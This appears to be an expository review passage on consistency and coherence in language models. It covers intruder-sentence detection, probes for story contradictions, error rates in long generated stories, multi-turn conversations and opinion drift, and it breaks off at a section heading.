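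Shen and colleagues took BERT and related models, which learn mostly by filling in hidden words and can read the text on both sides of a gap, and trained them further to spot intruder sentences. The best model, ALBERT-xxLarge, correctly judged whether a Wikipedia text had an intruder 81.7% of the time, against 57.3% for always answering "no". When trained on CNN news articles instead, it scored 66.6% on Wikipedia. When they trained only a small classifier on top and left the pre-trained weights unchanged, it scored 57.3%, the same as always answering "no". The classifier therefore couldn't extract whatever the model had learned about coherence in pre-training for use in this task.

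People scored only 66.6%. Shen and colleagues checked 100 of the texts whose intruders people had missed, and found that 93 required looking up facts. In those cases the model's advantage may come from having seen Wikipedia during pre-training rather than from recognizing incoherence.

They also edited about 100 intruder sentences in each of several ways to make them easier to spot. Changing "he" to "she", or "she" to "he", raised RoBERTa-Large's score at locating the intruder from 65 to 97 out of 100, while negating the sentence raised it only from 68 to 79. Negating a sentence that already doesn't belong doesn't always create a contradiction, and people also gained less from the negations (37 points) than from the pronoun changes (53). But the model gained about three times as much from the pronoun changes as from the negations, compared with about 1.4 times for people. A wrong pronoun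 can be spotted from the word itself, but a negation helps only if the model compares what two sentences claim.

Intruder sentences from the same document are even harder to detect. In *TEXT-CAKE*, Dini, Brunato and colleagues (2025) trained similar models to classify four-sentence passages as intact, having two sentences swapped, or having one sentence replaced by another from ten sentences later. The best accuracy was 63%, compared with 33% for guessing, and the models were worst at recognising the replacements. A sentence from the same document usually shares the passage's topic, names and style, so there are few superficial signs that it doesn't belong.

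### Stories that contradict themselves

De Langis and colleagues ran a more direct test using 25 pairs of stories like the one about Mary's cheeseburger. They took 18 pairs from a reading study by Michelle Rizzella and Edward O'Brien and wrote the other seven with help from the AI model Claude. Both stories in a pair contain the same target sentence, such as the one with Mary's order, but only one has an earlier passage that conflicts with it.

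All six models were post-trained, and two of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Every model had a higher average perplexity on the target sentences when those sentences conflicted with the earlier passage. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish contradictory stories from consistent ones. They tested each probe on story pairs left out of its training, so it could not succeed just by learning that the word "vegetarian" signals a contradiction in Mary's story.

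They placed one probe at the last token of the target sentence and another at the last token of the story. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. The first three numeric columns show how accurately each measure separates the two kinds of story, and the last shows the average difference between the ratings.

| Model | Perplexity of target sentence | Probe at target sentence | Probe at end of story | Rating gap, in points |
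|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 85% | 67% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 94% | 82% | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 80% | 68% | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83% | 96% | 82% | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 85% | 60% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 77% | 84% | 63% | 1.18 |

The probes did well at the target sentence, but by the end of the story the smaller models' probes were not far above chance. The models' ratings separated the stories even less well. Four of the six models rated coherent stories, on average, less than one point higher than incoherent ones, and asking for "true" or "false" instead did not help.

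So a model can register a contradiction without reporting it. But the comparison favours the internal measures, because the researchers chose the sentence at which to measure perplexity and place the probe. A model rating the story had to find the problem itself and distinguish it from harmless details. Qwen3 8B, for example, reasoned that it was "a bit odd" for a character who goes on walks to do extra workouts before and after them.

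It is unclear how much of this gap exists in pre-trained models. Post-training teaches a model to answer requests for ratings, so it may also cause the overly generous answers. The increase in perplexity is more likely to occur in pre-trained models, because measuring it requires no instructions and Takmaz and colleagues found a similar effect in models that were only pre-trained.

### Contradictory or only unexpected?

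A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is both unexpected and inconsistent, so a probe might respond only to the surprise. To check, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of each story that explains away the contradiction. In Mary's story, her friend Joan had overheard people discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger is still surprising after the talk of health food, but it no longer contradicts anything in the story.

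Probes distinguished the contradictory stories from the ordinary, consistent ones with 80–92% accuracy, but from the versions that explained the contradiction with only 41–64%. Both ranges use whichever layer of the model gave the best result, which tends to inflate accuracy, so the lower range is especially poor. The probes therefore seem to have mostly detected a clash between the order and the earlier talk of vegetarian food, whether or not the story had resolved it.

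People have this problem too, since O'Brien's readers also slowed down at the cheeseburger even when the story had explained it. But people can usually say afterwards that Joan was mistaken. The larger models scored higher on this comparison, with 64% for Llama 70B and 62% for Qwen 72B, which is at most weak evidence that they represent both the contradiction and its explanation.

De Langis and colleagues also report that models are more sensitive to events that violate their setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than to characters who violate a stated trait. They suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge, such as what deserts are like, than on facts that exist only in the story. That would matter for long-range coherence, because a model can get a story-specific fact, such as what a character eats, only from the earlier text.

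The probes support this, since they were more accurate on the ten setting conflicts than on the 15 trait conflicts. The perplexity evidence is less convincing. For the 18 original stories, de Langis and colleagues report that Llama 70B's perplexity rose from 16.0 to 31.3 for setting conflicts and from 6.3 to 11.7 for trait conflicts. The first increase is nearly three times as large in absolute terms, but perplexity almost doubled in both cases, adding about one bit per token. Measured as a ratio, the effect was larger for settings in four models and for traits in the other two.

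Human readers spent about the same time on both kinds of target sentence, 1.97 seconds for settings and 1.91 for traits. However, the researchers did not test whether inconsistency slowed readers more for one kind than the other, so people might share the asymmetry.

### Does the information fade or stay where it was?

De Langis and colleagues offer two explanations for why the probes do worse at the end of the story. The model may lose information about the contradiction as it processes more text. Or the information may remain at the target sentence, where later tokens can still retrieve it through attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier parts of its context.

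The way transformers work supports the second explanation, at least in part. A transformer that predicts the next token computes a set of activations for each position, and later text does not change them. Whatever the probe detected at "cheeseburger and fries" is therefore still there when the story ends. The final token's activations need to contain only what helps predict the next token, and Mary's diet probably doesn't help much after a closing sentence about something else. A probe on the final token could therefore fail even if the model would retrieve the contradiction once it became relevant.

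However, a model may be able to retrieve information without doing so. Most of the models gave both versions nearly the same score, even though the request for a rating made the contradiction relevant. De Langis and colleagues point out that Llama 70B had the largest rating gap and tied for the best probe result at the end of the story, as one would expect if good ratings depend on carrying the information forward. But Qwen2.5 72B had the same probe result and less than half the rating gap, while Qwen3 8B had the second-largest gap despite a probe result of only 63%.

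A more decisive experiment would stop the rating question and the answer from attending to the target sentence, while still letting the rest of the story attend to it. If the rating gap stayed the same, the model was using information carried forward by the later sentences, and if the gap disappeared, it had been retrieving that information directly from the target sentence. Until someone runs this experiment, the falling probe scores are weak evidence that sensitivity to consistency declines with distance.

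### Moving the same contradiction further away

All the stories in that study have a fixed layout, so the study can't show what would happen if the cheeseburger came ten pages later. Some other studies compare longer and shorter distances, but usually with different texts at each distance.

He, Long and Xiong (2025), in *Evaluating Discourse Cohesion in Pre-trained Language Models*, had models fill in a missing word that depended either on the adjacent sentence or on one further back. When the word was "one", standing for an earlier noun, RoBERTa-Large scored 67% on the near examples and 39% on the far ones. With synonyms, it scored 43% on the near examples and 59% on the far ones. The near and far examples came from different stories, so neither difference can be attributed to distance. These links between words also test cohesion rather than consistency.

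Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) tested models on much longer texts in *Finding Flawed Fictions*. They took a fact from the first act of a story, had a model rewrite the story with that fact reversed, and joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. People then checked that the result contained a contradiction. Post-trained models of the time, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, struggled with stories averaging 731 words. On a second set averaging about 2,700 words, nearly all the models did little better than guessing whether a story had a plot hole. Much stronger models have appeared since.

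*CLASH* (2026) cites a similar finding from ContraDoc, a 2024 collection of real documents with added contradictions, where models often missed the contradictions in longer texts. A longer document puts more distance between the two conflicting statements, but it also contains more text to search and more harmless oddities that a model can mistake for errors. A contradiction between adjacent sentences could therefore be just as hard to find in a long enough story.

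To isolate distance, an experimenter would keep the conflicting sentences the same and vary only the amount of neutral text between them. For *n* sentences of filler, the effect of the contradiction is

Δ(n) = L(target | conflicting fact, *n* fillers) − L(target | harmless fact, *n* fillers)

where L is the code length of the target sentence. If Δ(n) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, the model's sensitivity fades with distance. A constant Δ(n) would mean that it does not, at least over the range tested.

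Takmaz and colleagues made a small change of this kind. In some of their stories a manager eats a pear and an assistant eats an apple, and then the manager "again" eats an apple. Reversing the first two events had no significant effect on surprise in the Dutch-only models, but it moved the relevant fact by only one clause. Sun and colleagues edited chapter headings that were much further apart, but they tested only one distance.

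*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) already uses most of the design needed to measure Δ(n) directly. It measures how well the pre-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B predict a fixed 30-token passage after contexts of increasing length, first intact and then shuffled. Measuring Δ(n) would mean replacing the shuffled context with one that differs from the intact context in a single fact, placed further and further back.

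## What happens when a model writes at length

The experiments on contradiction gave models stories written by people or other programs. When a model writes its own text, each sentence becomes context for the ones after it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

In 2020, the OpenAI researchers who built GPT-3, a purely pre-trained model, reported that its samples sometimes repeated the same points across a document, began to lose coherence over long enough passages, contradicted themselves, and occasionally included sentences or paragraphs that did not follow from the rest. They linked only the loss of coherence to length. These were informal observations, and the researchers did not count the errors or say how long a passage had to be before it lost coherence.

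### Contradictions within a paragraph

Contradictions were common in very short texts. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, gave models a one-sentence prompt for a news article and had each write a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens. The models were GPT-3, two sizes of GPT-2, and Grover, which is similar to GPT-2 but trained on news. None of them had been post-trained. About ten trained crowd workers read each paragraph and sorted its errors into types. In one self-contradiction, Amtrak plans to lay off many employees but has no plans to cut employee hours.

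The workers marked about 12 self-contradictions for every 100 readings of a GPT-3 paragraph. The marks are noisy, since a second worker marked only 26% of the tokens that at least one worker had marked as self-contradictory. But the workers marked fewer self-contradictions in human-written paragraphs, and the texts are too short for the distance between statements to explain the difference. Pre-trained models of that generation were not reliably consistent even within a paragraph.

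The smallest GPT-2 contradicted itself less than most or all of the other models. Dou and colleagues suggest that its text was so incoherent, and strayed so far from the prompt, that it rarely made a clear point to contradict.

### Uncertainty builds up in a model's own text

Some measures, such as the count of long-dependent tokens in GPT-2's writing, don't need a reader to spot errors. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) used another in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, comparing how well a model predicts its own text with how well it predicts human text. They tested pre-trained models with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued a Wikipedia passage or a human-written story from its first 128 tokens, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens.

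Cao and colleagues averaged the code length of the model's own tokens at each position over 5,000 samples, and did the same for the tokens in human-written text. For a perfect predictor, the two averages would match at every position.

As a passage went on, the code length stayed level or fell slightly on human text but rose on the models' own text, and the gap widened. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had reported the same drift in GPT-2 and an LSTM.

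The usual explanation for why output gets worse with length is that the model learned to predict from human text but now has to predict from its own. One odd token makes the context less like the training data, which makes the next prediction less certain and another odd token more likely. Cao and colleagues analyse a simplified version, in which generation runs normally until the model picks a token it saw only once in training, and the output is much more random from then on. If the chance of picking such a token were 1 in 2,000 at each step, 5% of texts would contain one after 100 tokens and 39% after 1,000. Later tokens would therefore be worse on average, even though the chance of picking one stayed constant.

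This is good evidence that the writing of purely pre-trained models deteriorates with length, but the experiment measures uncertainty, not contradiction. A more uncertain model is more likely to pick an improbable word, which could contradict the story, as "cheeseburger" might in a story about a vegetarian, or could be a harmless surprise. The experiment also covers only about half of the 2,000 tokens between the mention of Mary's diet and her order. Post-training and a lower sampling temperature both reduce the uncertainty, but they also make the text less varied.

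### Statistical differences from human writing

Two studies from 2026 look for long-range differences between human and generated text without checking what either text says. Dasgupta (2026), in *Scale-Dependent Semantic Dynamics Revealed by Allan Deviation*, used a statistic from precision measurement. A small language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The angle between the lists for two successive sentences, *d*, measures how much the meaning changes from one to the next. For a block length of τ sentences, the Allan deviation σ compares the average change in one block with the average in the following block:

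σ²(τ) = ½ ⟨(d̄_next − d̄_this)²⟩

If the changes were independent, longer blocks would average them out and σ would fall in proportion to τ^−0.5. Shuffling a book's sentences gives roughly this result. In real text σ falls more slowly, because neighbouring changes are correlated. The exponent was −0.38 for human texts and between −0.37 and −0.47 for five models, so the models' texts resembled human texts over short stretches.

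Over longer stretches, the curves stop following this pattern. Dasgupta defines a "context horizon" as the block length at which the slope differs from its short-range value by more than 15%. Across 802 texts from each source, written from the same prompts, the horizon was 37 sentences for people and 26 for GPT-4 Turbo. It was 18 for Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and YandexGPT 3 Pro, and 13 for GigaChat Pro.

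Biology books are coherent, yet they also reach their horizon after a small fraction of their length, whereas novels showed no horizon at all. Claude 3 Opus's horizon of 18 sentences therefore doesn't show that it stays coherent for only that long. Dasgupta notes that the difference between people and models is harder to see when the horizon is expressed as a fraction of each text's length, so the difference may partly reflect how long the texts were. Dasgupta suggests that the models run out of new ideas and settle on a central one, which is closer to repetition than to contradiction.

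The measure could not detect the contradiction of Mary's cheeseburger, because it uses only the change from each sentence to the next and never compares page one with page three. If the sentence on page one made Mary a meat-eater, only the two angles on either side of it would change.

*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) studied much longer texts. Four post-trained GPT models each wrote 100 stories, in 20 parts, and the paper compared them with human-written texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. The method counts repeated strings of characters. For example, "banana" contains five two-letter blocks (ba, an, na, an, na), of which three are distinct, so there are two repeats.

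From such counts, Tanaka-Ishii estimates S(m), the effective number of different blocks of *m* characters that the text draws on, and fits a curve to it:

log S(m) ∝ m^β

If each character were chosen independently at random, β would be 1. The more a text repeats phrases, the more slowly S(m) grows and the lower β is.

| Model | Mean story length, characters | β, model's stories | β, human texts of similar length |
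|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 111,000 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 mini | 347,000 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The oldest model reused strings more than the human writers did, and the two newest reused them less. Tanaka-Ishii takes this as a sign that the newer models refer back less to what they have established and rely more on structure generated locally. Individual human texts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so GPT-5's average is only about one standard deviation above the human average.

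This statistic does not measure where in the text the repeats occur. Shuffling a story's paragraphs would change only the few blocks that span two paragraphs, so the story would score almost the same even if its new order made no sense. The statistic also does not distinguish repeating a fact from contradicting it, since "Mary never ate meat" and "Mary ate meat" share most of their characters. A β further above the human level does not necessarily mean less consistency. GPT-5's β is further above that level than GPT-4o mini's, but a version of GPT-5 ranked first on a benchmark that tests directly for contradictions.

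### ConStory-Bench

Li, Guo and colleagues (*Lost in Stories*, 2026) built that benchmark, ConStory-Bench, from stories in seven public collections. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn the stories into 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of these, 751 give the model little more than a premise. The others ask it to continue an opening, expand an outline, or fill in the plot between a given beginning and end. One prompt is about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who runs into a bull moose while making a late delivery.

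The same o4-mini then checks each finished story in four stages:

1. It searches the story for passages likely to conflict, using a separate prompt for each of five categories: timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, factual details, and narrative style.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and classes each pair as consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records the two quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reason they conflict.
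4. It puts the results into a standard format, so that a person or a program can look up each quotation.

In one of the stories, Dorian has blue eyes, and 11 paragraphs later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". In another, the narrator has been hitchhiking for a decade in one passage and for about six years in a later one. The benchmark's 19 subtypes of error also include abandoned plot elements and sudden changes of tone, which are not contradictions.

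To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were planted ones. Two professional web novelists each found fewer than one in five. People are evidently a poor standard for this task, as they were in Frick and Schüler's reading experiments.

Li and colleagues calculate the number of errors per 10,000 words in each story, then average across stories to get each model's error density. The last column below instead divides a model's total errors by its total words.

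| Model | Mean length, words | Errors per story | Mean error density | Total errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 | 0.40 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 | 0.73 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 0.20 | 3.664 | 1.23 |

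The two measures differ most for LongAlign-13B, the model with the highest mean density. Although the prompts asked for at least 8,000 words, 91% of its stories were shorter than 1,000. One error in a 500-word story counts as a density of 20 errors per 10,000 words, so a few short stories with errors can raise the mean a lot. LongAlign-13B's mean density is 32 times GPT-5-Reasoning's, but its rate is about 12 times as high when total errors are divided by total words.

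Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date as a ranking. All of these models are also post-trained, so the scores are only indirect evidence about pre-trained models. The benchmark is more useful for showing where errors occur.

Most of the errors were in factual details and timelines. Stories written from a bare premise usually had a higher error density than those written from an opening or an outline. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the density was 0.67 from a premise and 0.39 when continuing an opening. This may be because a model working from a premise has to invent more of the facts that it must later stay consistent with.

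Errors also tended to occur where the model was less certain. In stories by two Qwen3 models, average uncertainty about the next token was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest using high uncertainty to trigger a check. However, factual errors tend to involve names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are correct. A fairer comparison would be between the errors and correct names, dates and numbers.

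The checker's records also show how far apart the two contradictory statements were. Positions and gaps below are averages, given as percentages of the story's length.

| Type of error | Original fact | Contradiction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 20% | 39% | 31% |
| Dates and times | 23% | 49% | 30% |
| Characters' memories | 22% | 38% | 25% |
| Numbers | 23% | 41% | 24% |
| Names | 22% | 34% | 23% |
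| Narrator's perspective | 14% | 12% | 5% |

A gap of 25% in a 9,000-word story is about 2,250 words, somewhat more than Mary's three pages, so many of these errors are long-range. Slips in perspective, such as a switch from "he" to "I", are mostly local.

If contradictions joined two points chosen at random, the earlier point would on average be 33% of the way through the story and the later one 67%, with a gap of 33%. The actual gaps are a little shorter, and the contradictions come much earlier. A model that lost track of its story over distance should instead produce more contradictions towards the end. But the same pattern would appear if the checker was worse at finding contradictions late in a story, or between passages far apart.

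### Accumulation or decay

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors in a story grew roughly in proportion to its length. Suppose that errors occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per 10,000 words. The number of errors in a story then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a story of *w* words has none is

P(no errors) = exp(−r × w / 10,000)

For a 10,000-word story, this is exp(−r). The mean densities give 89% for GPT-5-Reasoning and 3% for LongAlign-13B. The 3% figure is unreliable because LongAlign-13B rarely wrote at that length. Its rate by total words gives 29% instead.

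Both chances are probably too high, because the checker misses errors. If it does as well on real errors as on the planted ones, the true number of errors is about 0.88/0.55 = 1.6 times the number it reports, and GPT-5-Reasoning's chance falls to 83%. But some kinds of error tended to occur in the same stories, which leaves more stories with no errors than the formula predicts.

At a constant rate of 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, a 100,000-word novel would have only a 32% chance of being free of errors, although the model would be no more likely to make one on the last page than on the first. Finding more contradictions in long stories than in short ones is therefore not evidence that a model gets worse with distance, because the expected number of errors grows linearly with length even when the rate stays the same.

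The rate of contradictions per pair of sentences can fall as a story gets longer, even if the model handles distant pairs no better. Doubling the length of a story roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so if the contradictions only double, the rate per pair halves. But the sentences in most pairs have nothing to do with each other, such as one about Mary's lunch and one about the weather on page one. The important quantities are how often a later sentence depends on an earlier fact, and how often the model then gets it wrong.

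In true decay, that second figure would rise with distance. Suppose a story says once, at the start, that Mary is vegetarian, and then describes her meals. With steady accumulation, each meal might have a 2% chance of including meat, so 50 meals would contain one contradiction on average and 100 meals would contain two. With decay, the chance might start near zero and rise by 0.08 percentage points with every meal, so 50 meals would again contain about one contradiction, but 100 would contain about four. Only the longer story would show the difference between the two patterns.

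An error total that grows linearly with length is weaker evidence against this kind of decay than it seems. Most references in a story may be to recent events, so a sharp rise in errors about distant facts would hardly affect the total. The stories of different lengths in ConStory-Bench also came from different prompts, and the models often stopped well short of the length requested. *ConWriter* (2026) controls length by requiring stories of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. It warns that forcing a model to keep writing may raise the error density, because the model has to introduce more characters and events while staying consistent with everything already established.

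Another problem is that the checker may miss more errors as stories get longer. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) applied the ConStory-Bench measure to much longer stories. For an early version of its writing system, the reported error density fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. The text became five times as long, but the number of reported errors rose only 1.8-fold. The paper attributes the fall in density not to better writing but to the checker, which cannot list every contradiction in so long a text. If a milder version of this effect occurs in stories of 10,000 words, real errors could be growing faster than linearly even though reported errors grow linearly.

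One result suggests that contradictions become more likely as a story goes on. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) had models tell stories in a simulated world over 20 steps and recorded when each story first contradicted itself. If the chance of contradiction were the same at every step, at least half of the first contradictions would come in steps 1 to 10, because fewer stories would still be free of contradictions after that. The share was 63% for a group of Qwen models, which is compatible with a constant rate, but 44% for a group of frontier models. The frontier models' rate must have been at least 27% higher in the second half than in the first (56/44 ≈ 1.27).

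This may not be decay, because a story contains more facts to contradict at step 15 than at step 5. The rate of contradictions per step can therefore rise even if the model handles each fact equally well at any distance. An experimenter could test for decay by again varying only the amount of neutral text after a fact, but having the model write the scene that depends on it. If the share of scenes that contradict the fact rose with distance, the model's writing would show decay.

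## Consistency within a conversation and between separate conversations

In a story, the model writes everything after the prompt, but in a conversation the user writes half the turns, can ask about things neither side has mentioned, and can start a new thread. Researchers documented contradictions in conversation years before models could write long stories.

### Early chatbots

The first neural chatbots learned only by predicting replies in existing conversations. In an exchange from *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), a user asked one of them about its job and then asked what it did. It answered first that it was a lawyer, then that it was a doctor. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) reported "wildly inconsistent" answers from a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. Its remedy was an extra input representing the speaker.

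Other researchers tried to detect contradictions automatically. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) defines a consistency error as an utterance that contradicts an earlier one by the same speaker, and assumes that every contradiction lies in a pair of sentences. A program can then compare a new sentence with each earlier one. This method misses cases like the four statements about dinner guests, where every pair is compatible but the whole set is not.

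Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, built a larger collection called DECODE. Crowd workers created 17,713 examples by extending existing dialogues so that the last utterance contradicted an earlier one. The researchers also collected 764 dialogues between people and chatbots, half of which end with the chatbot contradicting itself. In one, the chatbot describes itself as a stay-at-home mom, but when the user asks how many kids it has, it replies that it has none yet.

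Those two statements are only one exchange apart, so distance doesn't explain the contradiction. The chatbots had learned from Reddit threads and in some cases from a smaller set of dialogues, which makes them closer to pre-trained models than today's assistants are. The largest chatbots of the time had up to 9.4 billion parameters, and Nie and colleagues note that contradictions persisted despite this scale. We can't use the collection to estimate how often chatbots contradicted themselves, because the researchers balanced the two halves and told some workers to try to provoke contradictions.

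The study also compared two kinds of contradiction detector. One read the whole dialogue, and the other compared the last utterance with each of the same speaker's earlier ones. The pairwise detector performed better on the chatbot dialogues, which differed from its training data. Pairing removes the text between two statements, so this result fits the idea that intervening text makes contradictions harder to detect. But the pairwise detector also doesn't have to work out who is speaking, which may also explain the result.

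### Sticking to a wrong answer

A model can also be too consistent with what it has already written. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, and split each instruction into pieces. In one problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user, played by another model, first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact in each later message.

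The researchers ran each task ten times on 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations in all. Scores averaged 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. When the pieces came as a list in a single message, scores stayed at 95% of the original level, so splitting the information lost little of it.

The models' 90th-percentile score on a task fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. So a model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail in another that supplied the same facts.

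For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the earlier pieces, on four of the six kinds of task.

| How the facts arrive | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, plus all the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
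| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains every fact in the list, immediately before the model's last answer. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received only the list, so forgetting distant facts can't be the whole explanation. The two conditions differed in the conversation before the final message, which included the model's own attempts at an answer.

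Laban and colleagues found that models tend to give a complete answer too early, assume the missing details, and then rely too heavily on that answer. A model that assumes in its first reply that no snowballs melt may keep building on that answer after the user has told it otherwise. Two messages were enough to produce the effect, which is further evidence that distance is not the main cause.

The study measured task success and did not count contradictions. The cause of the failures is also in some dispute. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a misunderstanding of what the user wants rather than a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even frontier models have this problem, but that smaller ones can mostly overcome it by learning from their own single-message answers.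 This also suggests that the models already had the ability.

### Opinions that shift with the context

Models' opinions also depend on the preceding text. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a post-trained model a question with an empty context, gave it a task that filled the context with text, and then asked the question again.

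After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. GPT-5 changed 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it by supplying relevant facts. In a separate test on political questions, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5% after reading up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive material.

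The researchers also tested behaviour by having the models choose actions that imply an opinion, such as picking a vegan restaurant. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate, less often than its stated opinions did. Stated opinions mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, whereas choices kept changing as the conversation got longer.

On ten of the political topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. This would not be a contradiction if it were responding to good arguments, but a follow-up test suggests that arguments were not the main influence. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each topic, up to 200 of them, Grok 4 still changed 83–90% of its answers. The general slant of the texts seems to have mattered more than their content on the topic.

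Some answers would change by chance even if the model were asked twice in a row. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after researching the topics online, so chance probably explains little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. The study has no similar comparison for the moral and safety questions. The model always gave its first answer in an empty context, so each shift is a disagreement between that answer and one given in a long context.

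### Twenty questions

In all these conversations, the model's earlier statements were in the context. When a chatbot answers the questions in a game of twenty questions, the context doesn't include the object it is supposed to have chosen. A person in that role keeps one object in mind throughout the game. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chatbot never commits to one. Any object that fits the answers so far remains possible, and each new answer only narrows the set.

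Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, turned this into an experiment:

1. A model receives a list of ten numbers or ten objects, labelled 0 to 9, and an instruction to choose one secretly.
2. A second model tries to identify the choice by asking yes/no questions.
3. After each answer, the researchers copy the conversation into a side branch and ask there for the label of the chosen item.
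4. The main game continues without that question or its answer.

All the models were post-trained. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of turns in which the label changed. The last two show how often the yes/no answers in a game contradicted each other.

| Model | Label changes, numbers | Label changes, objects | Contradictory games, numbers | Contradictory games, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
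| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

GPT-4o never contradicted itself in the game, but its label changed at least once in every game. These models ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, so chance probably doesn't explain the label changes. The extra questions and answers in the context changed which label was most probable. Versions that reason before answering did not reliably do better.

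Nearly every game had at least one change of label, which is about what one would expect from a model with no commitment to an item. If the first label has no influence on the later answers, and each of the ten items is equally likely to be the one left at the end, the first label matches the last item 10% of the time. The label therefore changes in at least 90% of games.

The side branches never share a context, so when the model gives a label after question four, the label it gave after question three is not in its context. The branches are in effect separate threads that begin with the same text, and they agree only if that text and the weights lead the model to choose the same item each time. A model that always chose the first item on the list would pass the test.

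Within a conversation, unlike in a new thread, a transformer can still draw on its activations from earlier tokens, so it could in principle choose an item while reading the instruction and retrieve that choice later. The results suggest that these models made little use of this ability. Luo and colleagues report that the choice stayed stable only when it was written in the context.

*Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023), a survey of chatbots, makes the same point more generally. To stay consistent, a model needs private information in addition to the visible dialogue, or else the dialogue must spell out everything that matters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) argues for a private working memory, where a model could write down its secret word out of the player's sight. Its test splits the conversation into branches and asks in each one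 whether a different candidate is the secret word. A host with one word in mind would answer "yes" in at most one branch.

### How to compare separate threads

Besides questions that the weights can settle, a fair test of separate threads can use questions about a text that every thread receives. The experimenter puts each question in a fresh context, so that no answer can influence another, and then checks whether all the answers could be true together. Conflicts can have different causes:

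- Random variation: the model gives different answers to exactly the same question by chance.
- Sensitivity to wording: the probabilities themselves change when the experimenter rephrases the question or adds irrelevant text.
- Real contradiction: the model's usual answers to different questions can't all be true, however often or in whatever words the experimenter asks them.

For a yes/no question, the effects of chance and wording can be separated exactly. Let *p* be the probability of "yes" with one wording and *q* the probability with another. Two threads, one with each wording, disagree with probability

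p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The bracketed term is how often two threads with identical wording disagree, averaged over the two wordings. The last term is the disagreement added by changing the wording. If *p* and *q* are both 0.7, as in the earlier example, the 42% disagreement is all due to chance. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, the threads also disagree 42% of the time, but 9 of those percentage points come from the wording. An experimenter who asks each version only once can't tell these cases apart.

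### The same question in other words

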